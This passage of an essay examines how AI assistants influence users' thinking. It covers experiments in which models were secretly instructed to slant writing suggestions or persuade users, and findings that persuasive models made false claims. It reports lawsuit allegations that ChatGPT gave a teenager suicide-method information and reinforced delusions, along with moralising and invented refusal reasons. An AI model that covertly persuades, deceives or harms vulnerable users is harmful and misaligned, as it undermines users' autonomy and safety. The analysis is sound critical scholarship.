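Some redirections may leave users with more control. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Vice that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons. The decision then stays with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar interviewing style as a remedy for flattery. But questions can also steer. "Have you ever felt unsafe with him?" and "What first attracted you to him?" start the user thinking in opposite directions, so an assistant that asks only one sort of question is still conveying its own answer.

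### Moral comment

Parmer discusses energy bills with a smiling green face for households that use less than the local average and a frowning red one for those that use more. The face gives customers the information that somebody approves or disapproves, but it probably also works by making them feel pleased or ashamed.

The moral comment on assisted dying could also work in both ways, giving the user an argument to assess or only making them feel ashamed. In either case, the user already has an accurate account of the law and can see that the comment is an opinion, so making it once is unwelcome persuasion, not steering. It would become steering if the assistant kept repeating it until the user felt too uncomfortable to ask anything else.

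The greater danger is that the assistant's moral judgement shapes its legal answer. An assistant that disapproved of assisted dying could describe each way the legal safeguards might fail and leave out the evidence that they work. Every sentence could be true, and the user, who asked about the law, would have no reason to read the answer as an argument. A company that trained its assistant to stop moralising, without checking what the assistant selects and emphasises, could make its influence harder to notice without reducing it.

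### Slanted suggestions and opinions

Experiments show that people can absorb a slant from a writing assistant. The first large experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue one side.

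People who saw favourable suggestions were twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and critical suggestions had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Participants' opinions also shifted, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

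Only 10% of participants whose views the model supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed. Jakesch and colleagues call this influence "latent persuasion". A slanted assistant makes some opinions easier to express, much as a nudge makes some choices more convenient.

The study did not record what people thought beforehand, but its main successor did. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, ran two experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. They ended up almost half a point closer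 to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions had moved, but participants chose whether to accept any, so that comparison is less secure.

Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the live suggestions, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift. This finding is relevant to moral comments, which are more like the list than like suggestions that appear while someone is writing.

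Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions on the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who then wrote with a slanted version of GPT-4 shifted towards its position, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them afterwards, made no difference. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

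Parmer had to leave open whether people can set a heuristic aside once they see a reason to, and these failed warnings bear on that question. The people who were warned had such a reason, yet their views shifted just as far as those of people who weren't. They may not have known which suggestions to distrust, but neither would any user who knows only that an assistant is biased.

Researchers are still unsure why writing with a slanted assistant changes people's minds. People might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the model's points might come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how suggestions draw writers' attention at key moments, and how writers absorb the assistant's framing into their reasoning as they rework those suggestions in their own tone and from their own experience. Its findings do not establish cause and effect. Both this study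 and the experiments used assistants with built-in opinions, so they do not show how much an ordinary assistant's milder slant would change people's views. The experiments also do not show whether the changes last.

Using a writing assistant does not mean agreeing to this influence. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports which side effects 1,501 writers said they would tolerate. They were most willing to let AI make their writing seem clearer and more relevant. They were least willing to let it make them seem more politically extreme or less open to changing their views, but the study found that it had both of these effects.

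### If neutrality is impossible, can framing be wrong?

Every answer has to start somewhere, use some words and leave things out, so none is neutral. Enoch agrees that bacon has no natural place in a cafeteria and that no choice is free of outside influence, but he thinks an owner who places the bacon to change what people eat affects their autonomy more than one who places it there for no particular reason. That distinction would count against a company's argument that nobody can fairly complain of a slant because no answer is neutral.

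The company's conclusion doesn't follow anyway, because much framing is avoidable. An assistant can leave out moral comments nobody asked for, include the strongest argument on each side, and avoid claiming to be neutral when it isn't.

Other framing is unavoidable, but the company can still decide which way it leans. An assistant comparing two candidates has to mention one first. Suppose that going first wins over 2% of readers, and that a million undecided voters ask for the comparison. If the same candidate always goes first, 20,000 votes move that way. Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". If the assistant chooses the order at random for each voter, about 10,000 votes move each way and cancel out.

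Even with random order, some voters choose a candidate for a reason they would reject if they noticed it, as Parmer says of those who favour the first name on a ballot. But nobody has targeted them, and the influence gives neither candidate an advantage. Those two features seemed to separate acceptable from wrongful influence in Douglas's discussion.

Word choice needs a different approach, because an assistant can't sensibly pick terms at random. For example, supporters of legalisation tend to say "assisted dying", while opponents tend to say "assisted suicide". The assistant could use the term in the relevant statute, or mention both terms once and explain who prefers which.

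A slant that training produces by accident is harder to judge. Nobody intended it, but it would shift users' views just as much as a deliberate one. The company is less to blame at first, but becomes more to blame once it has found the slant, or could easily have found it, and leaves it in place. One check would be to invent two candidates, ask the assistant to compare them, then swap their party labels and ask again. If the assistant describes whichever candidate has a particular label more warmly, although only the labels have changed, the company cannot excuse the difference by saying that neutrality is impossible.

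No such check is necessary in the hidden persuasion case, because the assistant was trying to win the user over and could have avoided both the slant and the claim of neutrality.

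## How does refusing compare with persuading?

The hidden persuasion case assumes that an assistant can win a voter over. Several large experiments have tested this, usually by having people discuss politics or a conspiracy theory with a model instructed to change their minds. These experiments give a fairly good idea of how much an assistant can influence people by arguing, but nobody has equivalent figures for refusals.

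### How far one conversation moves people

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then talked for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against the theory. The others discussed an unrelated subject with it. Arguing against the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

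In 2026, the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about this study. Phelan wrote that the published analysis did not screen participants as the paper described, and that the public dataset contained stray rows. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses and an effect that was still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

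The content of the model's messages seems to have mattered more than who people thought wrote them. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, found that the effect on conspiracy beliefs persisted in most versions. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that it also occurs when people think the AI is a human.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The model argued for one of the two leading candidates over three to five exchanges. It shifted people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade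 them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

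Newer models can beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public and about 13 for the AI. The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

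When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasion also changes what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. In the contest with human experts, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers increased them by 7p.

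### Persuasive facts, true and false

In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive of eight strategies was telling the model to give facts and evidence. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point. Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive.

What made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make up information, which did not make it more persuasive.

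People are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. Someone can therefore know that an assistant is arguing for one side without knowing which of its claims are false.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether this makes falsehood as persuasive as truth. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

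| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Requiring accuracy weakened but did not eliminate the case for conspiracy theories, and it weakened the case against them much less. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in each experiment, the model promoting a theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, so checking each of an assistant's sentences for accuracy isn't enough to rule out hidden persuasion.

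There was some good news. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers set up a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion on people using an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

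Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The main difficulty was finding a chance to bring up basic income. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations with the group it was meant to persuade. Four in ten of these users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. When the subject came up, the relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

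The comparison doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker, because the hidden version was also shorter and appeared less often. It also differs from the hidden persuasion case, where the voter asks the assistant to compare two candidates, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to argue for one.

In a closer comparison from the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to be positive about it or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, though opinions about social media may be easier to shift than loyalty to a candidate.

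Some users seem to have sensed that something was wrong. Those with the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But the differences were only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so most probably did not notice.

Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with assistants. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01% of all American conversations.

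### Refusing and persuading side by side

The comparison needs three columns, because open and hidden persuasion differ from each other about as much as either differs from a refusal.

| | Open refusal | Open persuasion | Hidden persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is content withheld or added? | Withheld | Added | Some added, some quietly left out |
| Can the user see it? | Yes, but one reply does not reveal a double standard | Yes, though not which claims are false | Rarely |
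| Does it engage the user's reasons? | No, it gives none about the subject | Yes | Only with reasons that the assistant has selected for effect |
| How easily can the user avoid it? | Easily, if another source is available | Easily, by stopping or asking for the other side | With difficulty, because the user doesn't know about it |
| What is the measured effect on belief? | Nobody has measured it | About 9 to 13 points out of 100, or 0.36 standard deviations in the field study | 0.03 standard deviations over eight weeks, or 0.17 when users had to discuss the subject |
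| Whom does it reach? | Only people who make the request | People who agree to a conversation on the subject | Anyone who raises the subject or something close to it |

Refusals engage the user's reasoning least, because declining to discuss a subject gives the user nothing to think about. For the same reason, an open refusal is unlikely to change anyone's mind on the subject. The gap in the evidence does not mean that refusals have no effect. But people rarely have political conversations with assistants, which limits the effect of both refusals and persuasion.

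### Big influences and wrongful ones

How much an influence changes someone's mind is a separate question from whether it wrongs them. It would therefore be a mistake for a regulator to rank these practices by their measured effects, because the regulator would start with open persuasion and might never get to hidden persuasion.

Suppose a user who is undecided about basic income asks an assistant for the strongest honest case in favour. The assistant gives accurate evidence, says that it is presenting one side, and offers to present the other. The user's support rises from 40 to 70 on a 100-point scale. This is far more than the average change in any of these experiments, but nobody has interfered with the user's freedom of thought, because the user asked for the argument, knew it was one-sided, and could have rejected it or asked for a rebuttal.

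The voter in the hidden persuasion case might move by only one point but would still have a complaint, because the assistant falsely claimed to be neutral.

Hidden persuasion that shifts opinion by only one point on average can still meet Douglas's condition that interference must alter a mind significantly, because a small average can result from large effects on a few people. If it shifts a vote by one percentage point, it could completely change the vote of one person in every 100 and leave the other 99 where they were. For that voter, the change would be significant. The other 99 may not have suffered interference, but the assistant has still deceived them about its neutrality.

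The size of an influence affects how much harm a practice does and how urgently anyone should deal with it. Size may also matter in law, if courts decide that only serious interference violates freedom of thought. But even a small influence can be wrong because of how it works. If the assistant had invented its evidence for basic income, the user would have a good complaint, because they asked for a one-sided case but did not agree to false evidence.

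### Refusals that do more than decline

Critics can reply that this comparison makes refusals look more passive than they are. The clearest example comes from Costello and colleagues, who also told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories. The model simply refused in about 16% of conversations. In 62%, it argued against the theory, so its refusal to follow the researchers' instructions reached participants as persuasion. Belief fell by 14 points on average.

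This shows that an assistant can refuse one person by persuading another, but not that the participants had grounds for complaint. They could see the model's argument, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. The researchers had less reason to expect the model's help, because they had told it to mislead people.

A refusal can also include an explanation, which should be as honest as anything else the assistant says. An assistant that declines to write a political flyer and gives a false reason about itself misleads the user about the assistant without influencing their political views. If the false reason is about the subject, such as saying that no reliable research exists when it does, even a short refusal becomes a form of hidden persuasion.

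The reply is strongest when it concerns selective refusals on a very large scale. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppose two campaigns on opposite sides of a local referendum text voters. An assistant agrees to talk to voters for the first campaign but refuses to work for the second, which has to rely on volunteers. Voters never see this refusal. If the experimental results held, each conversation would move a voter by about 13 points for the first campaign and 5 points for the second.

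That advantage would disappear if the second campaign could get a similar model elsewhere. It probably could, since the Oversight Board found that some leading models refused none of its requests for flyers and poems. The 2025 experiments also turned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, into a persuader at least as effective as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But if every capable model refused the same side, the companies would have a great deal of power over the contest.

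If AI assistants helped one campaign persuade voters but refused to help a second, that would be an unfair use of power, though mainly unfair to the second campaign. Each voter would still hear an argument they could weigh and reject, much as they do when one side has more money for advertising. Voters' freedom of thought would be at greater risk if assistants also refused to tell them the second campaign's arguments, because they might never learn that the other side had a serious case. Refusals could set the agenda in this way, by affecting which questions and arguments people consider at all. This worry is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect for AI assistants.

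### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

The companies might answer that they never meant to favour anyone, and the causes of selective refusals are indeed unclear. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, proposes a definition of manipulation on which that would be no defence. It covers any "subtle and covert influence" that an AI system has on someone's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without their full awareness, whether or not anybody intended it. Cheong lists six elements:

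- The user's beliefs, ideas, behaviour or decisions change, even slightly.
- The change results mainly from interacting with an AI system.
- The user is not fully aware of the influence or has not given informed consent to it.
- It works through subtle mechanisms, such as biases in human judgement, emotional responses or personalisation.
- It may build up gradually over repeated conversations.
- It can affect large numbers of people at once.

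Cheong illustrates the idea with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. According to media reports, ERNIE avoided criticising China's policies but readily criticised other countries. This looks a lot like selective refusal, although Cheong considers it more intentional than most examples.

The definition fits someone who uses such a model to learn about politics better than it fits the user who wants a flyer. A person who asked about many countries, and got criticism of all but one, might gradually come to think, without knowing why, that this one had done less wrong. The user who wants the flyer already has an opinion, and there is no evidence that a refusal changes it, so Cheong's first element is missing. The double standard in that case is hidden and widespread, but it isn't manipulation of that user even under this broad definition.

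Leaving out intent lets auditors compare a model's answers about different governments, and lets researchers test how those answers affect people, without finding out what anyone at the company was thinking. It also suits a technology whose faults often come from training data.

Cheong's definition of manipulation is too broad because it counts even slight changes and requires full awareness, which few readers have. An honest answer that happens to put its most vivid example first could qualify. If the absolute right to freedom of thought prohibited everything the definition covers, an assistant could hardly answer a question about politics without violating it. The definition would be better used to find influences that need investigation.

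### When does influence become control?

Critics sometimes go further and say that AI companies could control what people think. Douglas and De Marco (2024), in *Do AI systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others?*, consider a similar claim about advertisements that AI targets at individuals. To them, subliminal advertising seems wrong and accurate, balanced product information seems acceptable. They see a large grey area between the two and ask at what point influence becomes a concern.

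On one natural understanding of control, you control someone's choice if you can reliably get the result you want, whatever they think of the reasons. None of the persuasion in these experiments comes close to that. In the 2026 contest with human experts, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, which is remarkable, but slightly more than half did not. The hidden persuasion about basic income was much weaker.

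A company might still determine the result of an election without controlling any of the voters. If the candidates were less than a percentage point apart, persuading one voter in 100 could decide the winner. The company would have to reach enough voters, and it could not be sure of succeeding, but it would not need to know whom it had persuaded.

Unlike persuasion, refusal lets a company almost certainly stop its own assistant from writing something, but gives it no control over what the user does next. If an employee is allowed to use only Copilot, the company also controls much of what they can easily find out at work, though it still doesn't determine what they conclude from the information they have.

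Falling short of control is no defence of hidden persuasion, since on Douglas's account even an unreliable method wrongs the people it works on.

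## What would make a refusal or safety message legitimate?

A company that never deceives its users can still wrong them if its assistant refuses requests or shows safety messages unfairly or without a good reason. What counts as a good reason depends on whom the company is trying to protect.

### Protecting other people and protecting the user

Refusing to help with a nerve agent protects the people it might kill. They have no part in the conversation, so the user's wishes cannot settle whether the assistant should help. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use its power against someone only to prevent harm to others. Declining to help someone needs much less justification than using power against them.

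Interventions for the user's own good are paternalistic. Soft paternalism means intervening when someone's judgement is impaired or they don't know something important. Hard paternalism means overriding the choice of a competent, informed adult because it seems bad for them. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the person and let them decide, unless that person is a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

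Warning a user that two medicines interact is the mildest kind of soft paternalism. Refusing to discuss a route with an experienced climber who knows the dangers of climbing without ropes is hard paternalism. The refusal restricts her less than physically stopping her would, but she may set out knowing less about the route. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its assistant to behave, generally supports helping her. When a legal activity endangers only the user, it asks Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

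Mill's bystander could see the bridge, but an assistant has little to go on except what the user types. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who developed the soft view in *Harm to Self* (1986), thought it permissible to interfere briefly to find out whether a dangerous choice is really voluntary. An assistant can do this by asking a question before it refuses or redirects the user.

### The death of Adam Raine

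Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. Over the following months he told it about his anxiety and then about thoughts of suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August.

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see what he was going through, and offered to draft a suicide note. They say OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with flags rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but never stopped a conversation. They also say the system gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%.

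The family also blames changes in OpenAI's rules. They say ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also said the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context (OpenAI, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, 2025). Fortune (2025), summarising the family's account, reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

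The case is still going on. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy (2026), in *Order Re*, grouped it with similar cases against OpenAI so that one court could handle them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported twelve cases. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would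 make OpenAI subject to strict product liability, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

The case for intervening holds whoever wins the lawsuit. A 16-year-old in acute distress falls within Mill's exception, death is irreversible, and refusing to discuss suicide methods takes away nothing he needs to think. But the intervention has to do more than repeat a phone number. If OpenAI's count is right, Adam received more than 100 suggestions to seek help before he died.

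The family calls OpenAI's instructions contradictory because they required ChatGPT to stay in the conversation without enabling self-harm. In principle, an assistant can do both by listening to someone describe their despair while refusing to discuss methods. Going back to outright refusal could make some users feel ashamed, as it did the grieving woman interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn*. The family's stronger objection is that OpenAI, they say, told ChatGPT to assume the best of users and forbade it to ask them what they meant. That rule would have ruled out even the mildest form of soft paternalism.

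### Leaving adults alone

FIRE accepts that words can harm adults, but argues that adulthood includes "the freedom to err". It compares alarm about chatbots to the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about an alien invasion, when hundreds of people wrote to the regulator but the feared consequences never came. It adds that American courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of speech on people who chose to hear it, such as rap listeners. If the law punished speech for the distress it caused, officials would decide which ideas were too dangerous to hear.

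Radio is an imperfect comparison because Welles broadcast the same words to everyone and could not know who was listening, while a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just written that they intend to die. Responding to such a message is soft paternalism even when the user is an adult, because a suicidal crisis can impair judgement and often passes.

FIRE's argument is much stronger for everyone else, such as people who ask about grief, bleak novels or dangerous sports. They have given no sign that their judgement is impaired, so the company has no better claim than they do to know what they can handle. The argument also applies to someone who is seriously ill and asks about the law on assisted dying, because a crisis message could treat a considered decision as a symptom.

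### Children

Mill excluded children from his principle, but they have freedom of thought too. Article 14 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child protects it and gives parents the right to guide a child in ways that fit the child's evolving capacities.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the Convention, applied this to technology in its General Comment 25 (2021). It encouraged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought, such as using software to analyse their emotions. It warned that automated systems may infer a child's inner state. It said states should ensure that neither these systems nor information filters are used to influence children's behaviour or emotions or to limit their opportunities.

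The Committee's warning most obviously applies to a chatbot that works out how a child feels in order to keep the child talking. Taken literally, it could also count against the protections that the families want, because software that detects distress infers an inner state too, and an assistant that refuses a child's question is filtering information. The Convention also protects children's right to life and makes their best interests a primary consideration, so it makes more sense to judge such software by its purpose. A company could defend detecting distress in order to get help for a child, provided it used the result only for that.

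Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2025 that adults should be able to get help with a story that depicts a suicide, but teenagers should not. This rule stops teenagers from disguising a request for suicide methods as fiction. It could also stop a 15-year-old from getting help to write about a friend's suicide, even though the assistant could help without giving any detail of the method.

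In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. Two months later eight states sued the company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to these controls and its break reminders. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

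One of the San Francisco cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a mentor, raised existential ideas he had not asked about and romanticised death. If this is true, the fault lay in how ChatGPT steered the conversation. Refusing to discuss Stoicism with teenagers would be a poor remedy, because trying to understand a philosopher is the kind of thinking that Article 14 protects.

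### Interruptions that protect thinking

Some of the lawsuits allege that ChatGPT itself distorted users' thinking, whereas critics of safety features tend to assume that users think freely until the company interferes. National Law Review reports allegations that the chatbot reinforced users' delusional beliefs, and FIRE mentions a man who reportedly became convinced that it was sentient.

An assistant that has agreed with every step towards such a belief is already influencing the user through agreement rather than good reasons. When it stops agreeing, it removes that influence. This is hardly paternalism, because the company is correcting its own product, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

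Assistants should be more careful when challenging a belief that the user brought to the conversation, because they cannot diagnose anyone and strange claims are sometimes true. During the Watergate scandal, Martha Mitchell, whose husband had been President Nixon's attorney general, told reporters about illegal activity by Nixon's aides. Many people dismissed her as unstable, but she was largely right. Psychologists now call mistaking a true claim for a delusion the Martha Mitchell effect.

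Suppose a user says their employer is spying on them. The assistant can ask what they have noticed, mention other explanations and suggest ways to check. These replies give the user reasons to consider, so they help whether the suspicion is true or delusional. Telling the user they sound ill, or ending the conversation, gives them no way to test the belief.

### Conditions for stepping in fairly

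Shaheed's factors for telling persuasion from manipulation, the Oversight Board's study and the developers' own rules together suggest five conditions:

- The user knows that the assistant has withheld something.
- Any reason the assistant gives is true.
- The assistant treats like requests alike.
- The user can get help elsewhere or appeal.
- The assistant adds no moral judgement that the user didn't ask for.

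The deliberately vague partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested fail the first condition, even though participants liked them. Models often invent reasons, and refusing without a reason is better than confidently giving a false one.

The one-sided flyer refusal fails the test of equal treatment, but equal treatment doesn't require identical answers. An assistant may respond differently to two people who ask the same question if one of them has just described a plan to end their life.

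A user who can't switch to another assistant, such as an employee who is allowed to use only Copilot, needs a person who can review a refusal. That person may be hard to find. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none of the four companies said there who was accountable for responsible AI.

A refusal or safety message can meet all five conditions and still be unwarranted. In the grief case, the helpline message could be open, truthful, consistent, easy to skip and free of judgement, but the user gave no sign of danger that would justify it.

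### The Oversight Board's standard for notice

The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users clearly when the law, company policy or government pressure leads an assistant to refuse a request or change its answer. The notice should identify the restriction and the country it comes from. The Board wants this notice for informal pressure from officials as well as formal requests.

There is a precedent on social media. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell users specifically why it had removed their posts, including whether a government had asked for the removal. Meta acted on the recommendation in 2024 and published evidence that users were receiving the notices.

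AI companies would find it harder to give the Board's kind of notice. When a moderator removes a post under a rule, the company can record which rule it was. A refusal that comes from a model's training leaves no such record, so the company may not know the reason. It could still give this notice when a filter blocks a request or when it has adopted a rule to comply with a particular law. In other cases, it could honestly tell users that the assistant declined, link to its rules and admit that the refusal may be a mistake.

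The Board's other recommendations address some of what notices would miss. It wants companies to look for and correct restrictions they never meant to adopt, starting with the choice of training data. It also wants them to publish how they handle government demands and to explain their safety measures to businesses that build products on their models. A bank's customers, for example, may not know whether a refusal comes from the bank or the company that made the model.

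### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Both companies have published rules that cover most of the five conditions. OpenAI says in its March 2026 account of the Model Spec that it wants people to be able to understand and help shape AI.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing openly | Prefers an explicit refusal or partial answer to weaker work presented as complete | Claude should "tell users what it can't help with (even if not why)" |
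| Moralising | Refusals should not be "preachy" or assume bad intent | Counts "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked" as a fault |
| Steering | The assistant should not pursue "an agenda of its own" | Influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign |
| Independent thinking | Embraces "intellectual freedom" | Claude should help people be "smarter and saner by their own lights" |

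The two documents agree closely. Both fall short of the Board's standard, because they let an assistant refuse without giving a reason.

OpenAI added intellectual freedom to its rules in a February 2025 revision, and its announcement said that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". The Raine family says the same revision weakened safety, because it took suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content and instead instructed the model to take extra care. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a rule that lets an adult talk frankly about suicide gives a vulnerable teenager less protection if the model handles the subject badly.

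OpenAI also intended the revised rules to cover every reason it wants its models to refuse. A complete public list would be valuable because a user could reasonably treat a refusal for a reason not on it as an error.

### Whether models follow the rules

Models only partly follow these rules. The refusals Li and colleagues recorded often presented even requests about suicide or self-harm as wrong, the kind of moralising both companies say they don't want. The Oversight Board's results for Claude Sonnet 4 show a clear failure of equal treatment, but Anthropic released that model before it published the current constitution.

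A model may also follow its rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. The Raine complaint quotes OpenAI's August 2025 statement that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It also cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, in which the model scored 100% on single messages and 73.5% on longer conversations. The two sets of tests used different prompts, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a company that tests only single messages will miss the longer conversations in which people are likely to confide most.

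Users also can't rely on an assistant to tell them what the rules are. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* asked two OpenAI models whether the company trains on users' conversations. GPT-4o said OpenAI does so only if users opt in, while GPT-5 said OpenAI may do so unless they opt out.

### The cost of exact reasons

In the May 2024 first draft of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule behind it. But the company had found that citing rules could sound preachy or accusatory, and that models sometimes cited rules that did not exist.

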